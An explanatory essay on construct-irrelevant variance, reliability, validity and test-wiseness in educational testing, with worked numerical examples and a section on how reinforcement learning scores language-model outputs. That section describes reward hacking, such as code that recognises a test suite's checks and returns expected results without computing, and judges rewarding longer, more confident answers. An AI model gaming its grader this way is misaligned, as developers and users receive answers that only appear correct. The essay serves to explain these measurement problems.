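# Construct-irrelevant variance and the exploitation of graders

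## What is a test score supposed to tell us?

In educational measurement, construct-irrelevant variance means systematic differences in scores that come from something other than the ability the test is meant to measure. For example, a pupil might get a multiple-choice question right by picking the longest option. Psychologists call the ability to exploit such features test-wiseness, and they have studied it in people for decades. A similar problem arises with language models, which developers train partly by scoring their outputs and making the high-scoring kind more common. These scores may reflect what pleases the scorer as well as how well the model did the task.

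The term rests on some more basic ones: construct, score, variance, reliability and validity. An ordinary school test is enough to introduce them.

### A mathematics test with a lot of reading in it

Suppose a school gives its 14-year-olds a written mathematics test worth 50 marks. Most of the questions are word problems, in which pupils have to work out the calculation from a paragraph about, say, train fares or a leaking tank. The pupils differ both in how much mathematics they know and in how well they read.

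The construct is the ability or quality that a test is meant to measure, in this case knowledge of mathematics. The National Research Council's *Tests as Measurements* (1999), a chapter from an American report on high-stakes school testing, describes a construct as an abstract skill, attribute or domain of knowledge. Knowledge of mathematics is abstract in that nobody can see it directly, so the teacher has to infer it from the pupil's marks on paper.

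A test score is a record of a performance, usually a number. Samuel Messick, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), used "score" much more broadly, for any summary of the regularities in what someone or something does on an assessment. His definition includes ratings, judgments, and measures of things other than people. His examples include the quality of artistic products and school dropout rates. The definition is broad enough to include a number that a computer program assigns to another program's answer.

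Variance measures how far scores spread out. It is the average of the squared differences between each pupil's score and the class average. If every pupil scored 31, the variance would be zero and the teacher couldn't tell from the test which pupils knew more. Testers rely on differences in scores to compare what pupils know, so they want to know what causes those differences.

In an invented example, half the pupils in a class are strong in mathematics and half are weak, and half of each group read well. The class average is 25 marks. Being strong or weak in mathematics raises or lowers a pupil's expected score by 8 marks, and reading well or poorly raises or lowers it by 4.

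| Expected score out of 50 | Reads well | Reads poorly |
|---|---|---|
| Strong in mathematics | 37 | 29 |
| Weak in mathematics | 21 | 13 |

Luck, such as a correct guess or a headache, also shifts each pupil's score, typically by about 4.5 marks, which is a variance of 20. Mathematics contributes 64 (8 squared) and reading 16 (4 squared), so the total variance is 100. The parts add up to the total only because reading and mathematics are unrelated in the invented class. In a real class the two would probably be correlated, and some of the variance would belong to both.

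Reliability is the share of score variance that would recur if the school measured the same pupils again. Here it is 80 out of 100, or 0.80. The 80 includes variance from reading, because a pupil who reads poorly in March will still read poorly in April and lose the same marks again. Those lost marks have nothing to do with mathematics, which accounts for only 0.64 of the variance.

In practice nobody knows the components in advance, so testers estimate reliability from the scores. According to the National Research Council, they usually give the test twice, compare two equivalent versions of it, or check whether pupils perform consistently across similar questions within one version. For essays and other work that needs a marker's judgment, they also compare the scores that different markers give. How high reliability should be depends on the construct. A test of adding two-digit numbers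 ought to be extremely consistent from question to question, while an algebra test of the same length will be somewhat less so because it covers a wider range of material.

Reliability also gives a margin of error. The standard error of measurement is the typical size of the luck component, 4.5 marks in the example. When a pupil scores 29, the teacher can say with about 95 percent confidence that the pupil's average over many such tests would lie between 20 and 38. This range allows for luck but not for the marks that poor readers lose on tests of this kind. The pupil who is strong in mathematics but reads poorly has a long-run average of 29, eight marks below an equally strong classmate, and retesting will not close the gap.

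More testing reduces the effect of luck. If the school gives two equivalent tests and averages the results, the luck variance halves to 10, reliability rises from 0.80 to 0.89, and the share of variance from mathematics rises to 0.71. As the school adds more tests, reliability approaches 1, but the share from mathematics approaches only 0.80 because averaging doesn't remove the reading component.

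Now suppose the school rewrites the questions in bare notation, so that reading no longer matters. The total variance falls to 84, of which 64 is consistent, and reliability drops to 0.76. Mathematics now accounts for all of the consistent variance and for 0.76 of the total variance, up from 0.64. The new version is a better mathematics test, but anyone choosing on reliability alone would pick the old one.

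### Validity belongs to what people conclude from a score

A highly reliable test measures something consistently. Validity concerns what it measures and whether that supports the conclusions people draw from the scores. A score may mislead because the test leaves out part of the construct or because it also measures something else, and the word problems have the second fault.

Measurement specialists would avoid calling the word-problem test itself invalid for this reason. Older accounts divided validity into three types, according to whether a test covered the right content, predicted some outcome of interest, or reflected the theoretical ability behind it. Messick argued for a single concept, an overall judgment of how well evidence and theory support the interpretations and actions that people base on scores. On this view validity is "not a property of the test or assessment as such",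 because scores depend on the respondents and the setting as well as the questions.

For example, if the invented class's test were given at a school where every pupil reads well, scores would vary only with mathematics and luck. The questions would be the same, but it would be much safer to conclude there that a pupil scored higher because she knows more mathematics.

The same test scores can be good evidence for one conclusion and poor evidence for another, so their purpose matters as much as the pupils. One teacher may want to know who has learned this year's mathematics, while another may want to predict who will cope with next year's physics course. The reading component of the scores is contamination for the first teacher but may be useful to the second, because the physics course relies on a dense textbook. Messick made the general point that when later performance requires both reading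 and subject knowledge, both sources of variance are relevant to predicting it.

This is also the official position of the profession in the United States. The National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME) publishes the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* jointly with the American Psychological Association (APA) and the American Educational Research Association (AERA). The 2014 edition defines validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support the interpretation of scores for a proposed use. It rejects the unqualified phrase "the validity of the test" and requires separate support for each intended interpretation. Under that rule, evidence that the school's scores track this year's mathematics would not justify using them for physics placement.

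The 2014 edition of the *Standards* still appears to be current as of early December 2026, though a revision is under way. AERA's press release *Members of the Joint Committee for the Revision of the Standards* (2024) named the committee. In 2026 AERA and NCME held joint sessions where the committee described proposed changes and asked members for feedback. According to NCME's *President’s Message* (June 2026), the draft was on track for public comment in early fall, and NCME's *President’s Message* (August 2026) still listed the revision as continuing work. The APA portal for public comments listed no draft of the *Standards* at a time when it carried a call closing on 6 November, but this is weak evidence because the organisations may collect comments elsewhere. The official download page, AERA, APA and NCME's *Open Access files*, offers no English edition newer than 2014.

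Messick treated finding out what scores mean as ordinary scientific inquiry. "High scorers know more mathematics" is a hypothesis, and "high scorers read better" is a rival that the evidence has to rule out. One approach is to compare the scores with other measures. For example, the National Research Council says that scores on a computation test should correlate with the ability to make correct change at a till. Other things being equal, they should also correlate less strongly with scores on a reading test than with scores on another computation test. In the invented class, scores on the word problems have a correlation of 0.4 with reading ability, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, while scores on the version in bare notation have a correlation of 0. A gap like that would give the school reason to examine how much reading the word problems require.

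Correlations don't show how pupils arrive at their answers, so testers also study the process and may ask pupils to think aloud as they work. If a pupil gives up halfway through the paragraph about the leaking tank, her blank answer doesn't show whether she can do fractions. An experiment could go further by having the teacher read the questions aloud to a randomly chosen half of the class, to see whether the poor readers in that half score higher. Messick thought that direct study of the processes behind responses was possibly the most illuminating evidence of all.

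All of this assumes that the score and the construct are different things. Messick treated a test as one of many possible indicators of a construct, so a score could be wrong. Some earlier theorists had held that a concept means no more than the procedure for measuring it. On that view, mathematical ability is whatever the mathematics test measures, and the word problems could not mismeasure it.

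### How training uses a score

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring what it does. Here the system is a language model, a program that writes text by assigning probabilities to possible continuations. Researchers call the model being trained the policy because they think of it as a rule for choosing outputs, one that makes some answers to a request likely and others rare. The grader is whatever assigns the score, and the score is called the reward.

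Training repeats a short cycle. The developers give the policy a request, perhaps one of the school's word problems, and collect several answers. The grader scores each answer. A training algorithm then adjusts the numbers inside the model to make high-scoring answers a little more likely and low-scoring ones a little less likely. After many rounds on many requests, the policy mostly produces the sort of answer that scored well.

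In one common version, the size of the adjustment for each answer depends on a simple subtraction:

push on an answer = its reward − the average reward of the answers to the same request

If four answers earn 1, 1, 0 and 0, the average is 0.5. The algorithm pushes the first two up by 0.5 and the last two down by the same amount. If all four earn 1, there is no push, and the policy learns nothing from that request. The algorithm works from differences between scores, as the teacher does when comparing pupils. The teacher can also ask why two scores differ, but the algorithm can't, because its calculation contains the rewards and the answers' probabilities but no separate term for whether an answer was any good.

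For computer code, the grader is often a test suite, a set of checks that run the program and compare its results with the expected ones. Where no such check exists, human raters can score the answers, but they are slow and expensive. Developers therefore often collect a limited number of human comparisons between answers and train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people would prefer. They can also use a judge, a language model that scores answers according to written instructions.

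Each of these produces a score in Messick's broad sense. Developers who train on that score as a reward interpret a higher number as a sign of a better answer, even if nobody writes the interpretation down. This is a claim about what the score means for a particular use, so it needs evidence, just as the teacher's claim about her pupils does.

When the claim is false, the model may be reward hacking or reward-seeking. Reward hacking is behaviour that earns high reward without doing what the designers intended, such as writing a program that recognises the checks in a test suite and returns the expected results without computing anything. Reward-seeking is choosing behaviour based on what the model believes its grader rewards. A model can hack its reward without seeking it, because training will strengthen a shortcut found by chance whether or not the model has any beliefs about the grader.

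The trouble can also be less dramatic than a rigged program. Suppose a judge marks two answers to the problem about the leaking tank. Both are correct and show the necessary steps, but one is longer and sounds more confident. The judge gives it 0.9 and gives the shorter one 0.7. The average is 0.8, so the algorithm pushes the long answer up by 0.1 and the short one down by 0.1. The mathematics is equally good in both, so the whole difference comes from the judge's taste. A judge with the opposite taste would have reversed both pushes. In most real batches, the answers differ in quality as well as style, and the reward reflects some mixture of the two. What does it mean for a reward to measure the grader and not the task, and how could anyone tell?

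## What are construct-irrelevant variance and construct underrepresentation?

Messick described two major threats to the meaning of a score, construct underrepresentation and construct-irrelevant variance, and thought every assessment suffers from both.

### Messick's definitions

Construct underrepresentation means that a test fails to cover important parts of the construct. Messick described such a test as too narrow. A mathematics test with no geometry is an example, if the school counts geometry as part of the mathematics it wants to measure.

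Construct-irrelevant variance is the systematic differences in scores that come from something other than the construct. It arises when a test is too broad. Messick called it "excess reliable variance". It is excess because the construct doesn't account for it, and reliable because the same differences would turn up again on another occasion. The marks a pupil loses to a headache on the day are therefore not part of it.

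Construct-irrelevant variance comes from other constructs, such as reading ability, and from the method of measurement. Messick's examples of variance from the method were response sets and the tendency to guess. A response set is a habit of answering in a particular way whatever the question, such as agreeing with most statements in a questionnaire.

Pupils' willingness to guess adds reliable variance to a class's test scores, and their luck in guessing adds random error. Suppose two pupils take a multiple-choice test with four options per question and no penalty for wrong answers, and neither knows the answers to 12 of the questions. One guesses all 12 and the other leaves them blank. The guesser gains 3 marks on average, and will gain about 3 again on the next test if the habit lasts. Her actual gain on each test depends on luck and is typically within about 1.5 marks of that average.

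An error that is the same for everyone adds no variance. If a generous marker gives every paper two extra marks, nobody's position in the class changes. The extra marks don't matter if the teacher only wants to rank the pupils, but if there is a fixed pass mark, some pupils who should have failed will pass.

### From "systematic invalid variance" to the modern term

The idea of construct-irrelevant variance predates the term. In 1951 the American psychologist Robert L. Thorndike wrote of "systematic invalid variance", a phrase that combines the two essential properties: the differences recur, and they don't come from what the test is supposed to measure. Four years later, Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl set out the theory of construct validity, which gave testers a more general way to ask what a score reflects.

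The pairing of construct-irrelevant variance with construct underrepresentation comes from Messick's 1989 chapter *Validity*, in the third edition of the handbook *Educational Measurement*. His 1995 article restated both definitions and applied them to essays, portfolios and simulations of real work. Thomas Haladyna and Steven Downing focused on construct-irrelevant variance in their 2004 article, *Construct-Irrelevant Variance in High-Stakes Testing*. They treated it as systematic error and discussed sources of it that threaten the interpretation of achievement tests.

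### Splitting a score into three parts

An equation makes the definitions easier to apply:

X = Q + G + e

X is the score a pupil receives. Q is the part that comes from the construct, G is the systematic part that comes from anything else, and e is random error. In their encyclopedia entry *Reliability*, Chen and Krauss (2004) call these three components the construct of interest, "constructs of disinterest" and random errors of measurement.

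Classical true score theory, which Charles Spearman began to develop in 1904, divides a score into only two parts, X = T + E, where T is the true score and E is random error. The name "true score" is misleading, because T is the average a person would get over an endless series of equivalent tests, and that average includes G as well as Q. Chen and Krauss stress that a true score represents someone's consistent response to a test, which may differ from their real level. A person who takes an intelligence test in a humid, noisy room with constant interruptions has a different true score than they would in a cool, quiet room. Petersen (2024), in *Reliability*, likewise distinguishes the classical true score from the "Platonic" one, which would have to match the construct exactly.

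Now suppose that Q, G and e are unrelated to one another in a large group of pupils, with variances of 60, 30 and 10. The total variance is 100. Reliability counts Q and G together:

reliability = (60 + 30) / 100 = 0.90

The correlation between the score and the construct gives credit only for Q. To find it, divide the covariance of X and Q, which measures how far they vary together, by the square root of the product of their variances. Since G and e are unrelated to Q, the covariance is simply the variance of Q:

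correlation of X with Q = 60 / √(100 × 60) = √0.60 ≈ 0.77

Chen and Krauss note that reliability sets an upper limit on how well a measure can reflect its construct. Expressed as a correlation, the limit is the square root of the reliability, or about 0.95 in this example. G accounts for the whole drop from 0.95 to 0.77. If all three parts follow bell curves, the higher-scoring of two randomly chosen pupils knows more mathematics about 78 percent of the time. If the 30 points of irrelevant variance had come from mathematics instead, the figure would be about 90 percent.

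The parts are usually related in practice, since pupils who read well tend to be better at mathematics too. If Q and G keep their variances but have a correlation of 0.5, the score's correlation with the construct rises to about 0.88. The test then looks better for the group as a whole, but it is just as unfair to a pupil who is good at mathematics and reads badly, because she still loses the same marks.

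Some later writers drop the requirement that irrelevant variance be reliable. The teaching text *Unified validity and threats* uses "construct misrepresentation" for tests that reflect anything besides the target construct, "including systematic and random error", and treats the result as construct-irrelevant variance. On that usage, the irrelevant variance in the example would be 40. The broader usage is understandable, since luck has nothing to do with mathematics either, but it combines two problems with different remedies. A longer test reduces the effect of e but doesn't change G's share of the marks, so a school that knew only the combined figure of 40 couldn't tell whether more questions would help.

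### Why giving the test again doesn't reveal G

When the school gives an equivalent test a month later, each pupil has the same Q and the same G, with a fresh draw of luck:

first score = Q + G + e₁

second score = Q + G + e₂

The two sets of scores have a covariance of 90 and a correlation of 0.90. Both depend only on the sum of the variances of Q and G, so any other split of the 90 between them would give the same result.

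| Variance from Q | Variance from G | Variance from e | Correlation between two testings | Correlation with the construct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 0 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 60 | 30 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.77 |
| 30 | 60 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.55 |

A school with only the retest scores can't tell which row applies to it. Averaging many tests doesn't solve the problem either, for the same reason as with the word problems. In the 60/30/10 case, averaging can raise the correlation with the construct only to about 0.82.

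The school needs information from outside the test. Suppose it also examines the pupils orally, and the oral marks contain the same Q with a variance of 60, a different irrelevant part (such as confidence in speaking) with a variance of 30, and random error with a variance of 10. Written and oral marks share only Q, so their correlation is 0.60. From the gap between 0.60 and 0.90, the school can infer that a third of the consistent variance in the written test is specific to written testing.

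This comparison has two weaknesses. The written and oral examinations might cover different parts of mathematics, so some of the gap between them would reflect differences in the construct itself. And if the pupils who read badly are also shy speakers, the irrelevant parts of their two scores overlap, which raises the correlation between the examinations and leads the school to underestimate the problem.

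*Identifying Construct-Irrelevant Variance and Construct Under-Representation as Support of External Evidence* (Case, 2020) tested a more general version of the approach with simulated data. This version relies on what Cronbach and Meehl called a nomological net, the lawful relationships between a construct and other variables. For example, if theory predicts how mathematical knowledge should relate to hours of study and later grades, then scores that partly measure something else should fit the prediction less well.

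Case ran one simulation study for each of Messick's two threats. Each study covered 512 combinations of four sample sizes, four strengths of the link between a construct and its indicators, four strengths of the relationships among constructs, four statistical models, and two validity conditions. Model fit could reveal both threats, particularly when the links and relationships were strong. In an example with real data, the models also fitted less well after Case deliberately introduced sources of invalidity.

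These results support using evidence from outside the test, but Case simulated the data and so knew which relationships were correct, which a school would not. When a model fits real scores badly, the fault may lie in the test or in the theory of how mathematics relates to study and grades.

### When part of the construct is missing

To represent underrepresentation in the equation, divide Q into a part that the test covers and a part that it doesn't. Let the school's idea of mathematics consist of algebra, with a variance of 40, and geometry, with a variance of 20, and let the two be unrelated for the moment. Together they make up the earlier 60. If the test contains only algebra, the score becomes:

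X = Q(algebra) + G + e

With G and e still at 30 and 10, the total variance is 80. Reliability is 70/80, or about 0.88, only slightly below the original 0.90. The correlation with mathematics as a whole is 40 / √(80 × 60), or about 0.58, compared with 0.77 when the test included geometry. Even if the school removed G and e altogether, leaving a pure and perfectly reliable algebra test, that correlation would be only 0.82.

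The damage depends heavily on how strongly the parts of the construct correlate. If algebra and geometry correlate at 0.8, that pure algebra test correlates at about 0.97 with the whole construct, because pupils who are good at one are nearly always good at the other. Leaving geometry out then does very little harm, at least while pupils keep learning both.

A tester can find G in the scores with the right comparison, but an omitted topic contributes nothing to the scores, so the tester has to look for it by comparing the test with a description of the construct. *Unified validity and threats* recommends making a test outline, which is a plan of the content the test should cover, and having subject matter experts check it. It adds that experts also need to review the individual questions, because an outline doesn't show their content.

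The same text also makes the stronger claim that underrepresentation itself introduces construct-irrelevant variance. The example suggests a more limited claim, that underrepresentation can increase the irrelevant share of the variance without adding any irrelevant variance. When geometry is omitted, G's variance stays at 30, but its share rises from 30 percent to 37.5 percent because the total shrinks.

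Fixing one threat can make the other worse. A school worried that its algebra test is too narrow might add a project in which pupils plan a garden, with measurements, costs and a written report. The project covers more of mathematics, but it also rewards reading, writing and perhaps some knowledge of gardens. Messick warned specifically about "authentic" assessments like this, which imitate real-world tasks, because people handle complicated situations partly by using clues in the context that may have nothing to do with the construct.

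### Too easy for some and too hard for others

Messick divided construct-irrelevant variance into two kinds, based on whom it affects and whether it raises or lowers their scores. One kind, construct-irrelevant difficulty, makes scores too low for some people because the task contains an obstacle that isn't part of the construct. His example is a test of subject knowledge that demands too much reading, so poor readers and people with limited English get scores that understate what they know.

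Construct-irrelevant easiness makes scores too high for some people. It can arise when a question contains an unintended clue, or when the material is familiar. In a reading comprehension test, a pupil who already knows the passage can answer the questions without working out what it means. Messick gave a similar example from music. A sight-reading exercise is supposed to show how well musicians play a piece they haven't seen before, but some may have already practised it.

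Easiness can add little variance even when it has a large effect on individuals. If three pupils in a class of 30 already know the passage, each might gain 6 marks. Provided familiarity is unrelated to everything else that affects the scores, it adds only 3.24 to the variance, which would be hard to notice in a total variance of around 100. But those three scores are 6 marks too high, and the pupils may displace classmates from a prize or a place in a higher set. If all 30 knew the passage and gained 6 marks each, familiarity would add no variance, although every score would be wrong as a measure of reading.

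Group differences attract most of the attention because irrelevant difficulty that affects one group more than another is a major source of unfairness. *Unified validity and threats* gives the example of a word problem about a beach holiday, which may be easier to follow for pupils who live near the coast. Testers look for such questions by studying differential item functioning. They match pupils from two groups on overall ability, usually by total score, and check whether the matched pupils do equally well on each question. If inland pupils do worse on the beach question than coastal pupils with the same total, the question needs further review.

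Matching on total scores works best when only a few questions have the fault. If every question requires a lot of reading, poor readers lose marks throughout the test and their totals fall. A poor reader then gets matched with a better reader who knows less mathematics, and no single question stands out.

### Who decides what is irrelevant?

People often disagree about which abilities belong to mathematics, though we have so far assumed that the school knows. Messick called the question of what counts as irrelevant "tricky and contentious". His example was skill in communicating mathematical ideas. One might well regard differences in that skill as irrelevant to an assessment of mathematical knowledge. But in 1989 the National Council of Teachers of Mathematics, an American organisation, had published content standards that described a broader construct, "mathematical power", which includes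 both knowledge and communication.

The numbers show how much depends on the choice. Suppose a test asks pupils to explain their answers, and the variance of its scores consists of 60 from knowledge, 30 from communication and 10 from luck. An alternative test asks for answers only, with 60 from knowledge and 10 from luck. If mathematical power is the sum of the two abilities as they appear in the longer test, each test has the following correlations with the two constructs:

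| | Correlation with mathematical knowledge | Correlation with mathematical power |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with explanations | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| Answers only | 0.93 | 0.76 |

Two schools with the same scores should prefer different tests if they want to measure different things. A school that wants to measure knowledge should prefer the test without explanations, because a large part of the other test is irrelevant to knowledge, while a school that wants to measure mathematical power should prefer the test with explanations, because the other test leaves out part of the construct.

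This could make the concept look arbitrary, because a test developer could answer any complaint by widening the construct to include whatever the test measured. Messick responded that the developer has to argue for the wider construct, by showing that the disputed ability is more plausibly a relevant part of it than a rival explanation of the scores. An obvious safeguard is to write down what the construct includes before anyone sees the scores.

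If poor writers get low marks in mathematics because of irrelevant demands on their writing, Messick regarded the harm to them as a measurement problem that testers should investigate. He regarded any harm from marks that accurately describe their mathematics as a matter of social policy.

Some organisations adjust scores for social ends, for example by comparing candidates only with members of their own group. Messick described this as using construct-irrelevant variance on purpose. He asked psychologists to distinguish such controversial procedures from valid measurement, because the adjusted score no longer has its original meaning.

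### Is validity simply a matter of cause and effect?

In Messick's approach, the case for calling something irrelevant depends on evidence and argument about what a score means. In *The concept of validity* (2004), Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden proposed a much simpler definition, under which a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variation in the results. They presented this as a shift in emphasis from knowledge, meaning and correlation to existence and causation.

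A mercury thermometer fits the definition because temperature exists and changes in it move the mercury. Both facts were true before anyone collected evidence for them, so on this account the thermometer was valid from the start. Shoe size correlates with reading ability among schoolchildren because older children have bigger feet and read better. But reading ability doesn't make feet grow, so shoe size isn't a valid measure of it, however strong the correlation.

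The two accounts differ most clearly when good evidence turns out to be misleading. Suppose testers build a strong case that a test measures some attribute, and scientists later discover that the attribute does not exist. On the causal account, the test was never valid. On Messick's account, validity is a judgment of how well evidence and theory support an interpretation, so the testers could have been justified in calling the interpretation valid at the time. Supporters of the causal account can reasonably object that this confuses having good reasons for a claim with the claim being true.

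Messick died in 1998, so the reply has to come from his earlier work and from later writers. His 1995 article relies on more than correlation. It describes what the psychologist Susan Embretson had called construct representation as a fundamental part of validation. Researchers break a task into the mental processes it requires and model how those processes produce a response. For a word problem, the model might include understanding the paragraph, choosing a calculation and carrying it out. Building such a model is very close to asking what causes the scores.

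Whether attributes are real matters a great deal to the causal account, but it mattered to Messick too. Markus explains in *Four Takes on Construct Validity* that the original theory of the 1950s grew out of logical empiricism, a school of philosophy that tied scientific concepts closely to observation. Messick and others later recast the theory in realist terms, which treat the attributes behind the scores as real. A defender of Messick can add that even if validity is a causal fact, a school still has to find out whether that fact holds for its own test, which would take much the same evidence that Messick asked for.

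This reply narrows the disagreement considerably but leaves open whether the word "validity" should refer to the causal fact or to the strength of the case for an interpretation. Markus also describes newer proposals, including Kathleen Slaney's suggestion that construct validity should concern the term people use for an attribute more than the attribute itself. The second edition of *Frontiers of Test Validity Theory* (2025) still discusses unresolved issues in measurement, causation and meaning.

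The two conditions in the causal definition don't require the attribute to be the *only* cause of differences in scores. In the 60/30/10 example, knowledge of mathematics causes variation in the scores, so the test is valid for measuring mathematics. If G consists of reading ability, the same test is also valid for measuring reading. The definition alone gives no reason to prefer a test in which G has a variance of 5 to one in which it has a variance of 30. Someone who accepts the definition can say that this difference concerns measurement quality and should have a separate name. Messick's vocabulary makes it part of validity, which is more convenient for anyone who wants to know how far to trust a score.

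The causal account is more demanding about constructs like mathematical power. A council of teachers can decide that communication and knowledge belong together, but its decision doesn't create a single attribute that causes pupils to answer as they do. If mathematical power is only a name for the sum of two abilities, a strict reader of the definition might accept that a test measures each ability but deny that it measures mathematical power. Under Messick's approach, the school may use the composite if it can defend the interpretation.

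Dividing a score into Q and G uses each account. The read-aloud experiment could help to answer the causal question of whether reading ability affects the marks. But no experiment on the pupils can settle whether the resulting variance belongs in Q or in G, because that depends on what the school wants to conclude from the marks. Sometimes the choice is easy. A pupil who gains marks by picking the longest option is using a real skill, a form of test-wiseness, but few, if any, mathematics teachers would want the test to measure it.

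## What is test-wiseness, and is it one skill or many?

*An Analysis of Test-Wiseness* (Millman, Bishop and Ebel, 1965) defines test-wiseness as a person's "capacity to utilize the characteristics and formats of the test", or of the test-taking situation, to get a high score. Researchers quote this definition more often than any other, according to Yang (2000) in *Effects of Test-Wiseness upon Performance on the Test of English*, a doctoral thesis that also reviews earlier research. The 1965 paper also lists test-taking strategies, including picking the longest option.

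The definition is broad enough to cover both a pupil who reads the instructions twice and one who notices that only one option fits the grammar of the question. Millman and his colleagues added that test-wiseness is logically independent of knowledge of the subject, a claim that later researchers disputed.

### Strategies for any test and strategies for a particular examiner

Millman and his colleagues sorted the strategies into six groups. Four work on almost any test, while the other two depend on knowing something about the examiner or the test's purpose.

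| Group | Where it works | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using time | Any test | Skip a hard question and return to it later | Avoids losing marks |
| Avoiding errors | Any test | Work out exactly what the question asks | Avoids losing marks |
| Guessing | Any test | Always guess if wrong answers cost nothing | Gains marks |
| Deductive reasoning | Any test | Reject two options if each implies the other | Gains marks |
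| Considering intent | A familiar examiner | Answer at the level of sophistication the examiner expects | Avoids losing marks |
| Using cues | A familiar examiner | Choose the longest option if this examiner's right answers are usually the longest | Gains marks |

The guessing strategies are mostly arithmetic. Suppose a test has four options per question and deducts a third of a mark for each wrong answer. A blind guess gains nothing on average, because 1/4 − (3/4 × 1/3) = 0. But a pupil who can rule out one option gains an average of 1/9 of a mark by guessing among the other three, and ruling out two raises the average gain to 1/3. Millman and his colleagues therefore recommended guessing despite a penalty whenever the test-taker can eliminate enough options.

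Cues carry over less well from one examiner to another. Suppose one teacher makes the right answer the longest option 40 percent of the time. A pupil who notices this and picks the longest option will average 4 marks on ten four-option questions she can't answer, compared with 2.5 from random guessing. If another teacher's right answers are the longest only 20 percent of the time, the same habit will average 2 marks, which is worse than guessing. In practice, many examiners share the same habits, so cues carry over better than this example suggests.

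The last column of the table matters for interpreting scores. If a pupil runs out of time on a test that isn't meant to measure speed, her score understates what she knows. Learning to budget her time makes the score more accurate, while learning to spot the longest option makes it less accurate. Neither skill is part of the construct, but a school would have good reason to teach time budgeting and little reason to teach pupils to spot the longest option.

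### What the cues look like

Allan (1992) wrote a test of test-wiseness for learners of English in Hong Kong, and *The Relationships between Test-Wiseness and the English Listening Test Scores* (Tsuchihira, 2008) includes several of its questions. In one, test-takers choose what Charles Dickens's *Hard Times* is about from four options: international finance, life in the twentieth century, the adventures of a strong man, and the difficult life of a factory worker. Someone who has never heard of the novel can match "hard" with "difficult" and choose the last one.

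Another question is why some tribesmen were easily frightened by soldiers. The options are "not warlike", "non-aggressive", "peace-loving" and "unarmed". The first three mean much the same thing and only one answer can be right, so a test-wise reader rejects all three and chooses "unarmed". A later question about a fact concerning the same tribesmen includes the option that soldiers threatened them, and anyone who remembers the earlier question can tell that this is the answer.

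Smith (1982) described a subtler cue called convergence. His example has four options and no question:

- before breakfast
- on a full stomach
- with meals
- before going to bed

The right answer is "before breakfast". Two of the other options are about food and one is about a time of day, while "before breakfast" is about both.

Convergence arises because wrong options have to be plausible, so they tend to resemble the right answer. Suppose a mathematics teacher writes a question with the answer 3/4. She adds −3/4 for pupils who lose track of the sign, 4/3 for those who turn the fraction upside down, and 3/8 for those who double the denominator. Each wrong option is one change away from 3/4 and two from the other wrong options. A pupil can find the answer by looking for the option that most resembles the rest.

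When Smith showed adults the options without the questions, they chose the right answer more often than they would have by chance. In another study, secondary-school students trained to use convergence scored higher on a verbal section of the SAT, the American university entrance test, than classmates who had learned other test-taking skills. Smith didn't think a question open to convergence was necessarily badly written. That seems fair, because making the wrong options less like the right one would often make them easier to reject.

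### Four ways of getting a mark

Rogers and Bateson (1991) divided the number of correct answers on a multiple-choice test into four parts:

total = known answers + random guesses + test-wise answers + educated guesses

A known answer comes from knowledge of the subject, which is what the test is supposed to measure. A test-wise answer comes from using a cue. A random guess is a lucky choice among all the options, while an educated guess is a random choice among those left after the test-taker has eliminated some.

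Suppose two pupils take a 50-question mathematics test with four options per question. Each knows 28 of the answers. The first guesses blindly on the remaining 22 questions. The second finds cues that settle 4 of them, narrows 12 down to two options each, and guesses blindly on the last 6.

| Expected marks | Guesses blindly | Test-wise |
|---|---|---|
| Known answers | 28 | 28 |
| Random guesses | 5.5 | 1.5 |
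| Test-wise answers | 0 | 4 |
| Educated guesses | 0 | 6 |
| Total | 33.5 | 39.5 |

The teacher sees only the totals and may reasonably conclude that the second pupil knows more mathematics.

That conclusion might even be partly right, depending on how the second pupil eliminated the options. Rogers and Bateson found that the reasoning strategies work mainly for people with partial knowledge, meaning knowledge that is relevant to a question but not enough to answer it directly. Imagine a question where options A and B mean the same thing, C is false and D is right. A pupil with partial knowledge recognises that A and B are equivalent and that C is false, but can't tell whether D is true. The probability of a right answer then depends on both her knowledge and her test-wiseness:

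| | Not test-wise | Test-wise |
|---|---|---|
| No partial knowledge | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Partial knowledge | 0.33 | 1.00 |

Test-wiseness alone is useless here, because a pupil who doesn't understand A and B can't see that they are equivalent. Partial knowledge alone helps a little by ruling out C, and a pupil with both can find the answer. Some other cues, such as an option's length or its position in the list, require no knowledge of the subject.

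Rogers and Bateson studied 936 students in their last year of school in British Columbia, who took a 24-question test of test-wiseness along with their provincial examinations. They interviewed 36 students who scored high on test-wiseness and 41 who scored low, asking them to think aloud while answering questions that contained deliberate flaws. Students generally tried to answer from knowledge first. If that failed, the test-wise students looked for a cue, and if they found none, they eliminated the options they could and guessed. The others tended to guess at once or leave the question blank.

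Partial knowledge creates a problem for the equation X = Q + G + e, in which Q is the part of a score that comes from the construct and G is the systematic part that comes from anything else. An educated guess belongs partly to Q and partly to G. A pupil who rejects two options because she knows they are false has shown some knowledge of mathematics, even if a cue drew her attention to those two. Partial knowledge is also another reason why Q and G may be correlated, since the pupils best able to exploit the cues are often those who already know a fair amount.

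One way to score partial knowledge directly is elimination scoring, a method from education in which students cross out wrong options until they are unsure (Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber, 2025, *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?*). This separates a student who can eliminate two options from one who can eliminate none, but it wouldn't show whether the first student relied on knowledge or on a cue.

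### How much did test-wiseness matter on the TOEFL?

Yang applied this account to the Test of English as a Foreign Language (TOEFL), which about 800,000 people took each year in the mid-1990s. More than 2,400 North American colleges and universities used its scores in admissions. One might expect professional test developers to have removed most of the cues.

In Yang's study, 390 Chinese TOEFL candidates took a practice version of the exam and a modified version of Rogers and Bateson's test of test-wiseness. Yang counted an exam question as susceptible to test-wiseness only if two judges agreed that it contained a usable cue and the candidates' answers also suggested that it did. Between 48 and 64 percent of the listening and reading questions met both conditions. Candidates scored significantly higher on these questions than on the others.

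The percentages count questions where a cue *could* help. Many candidates would have known the answers anyway, so the percentages don't mean that candidates earned half their marks through test-wiseness. The higher scores on susceptible questions are also weaker evidence than they look, because Yang used the same candidates' answers to help decide which questions were susceptible, and those questions may have been easier for other reasons.

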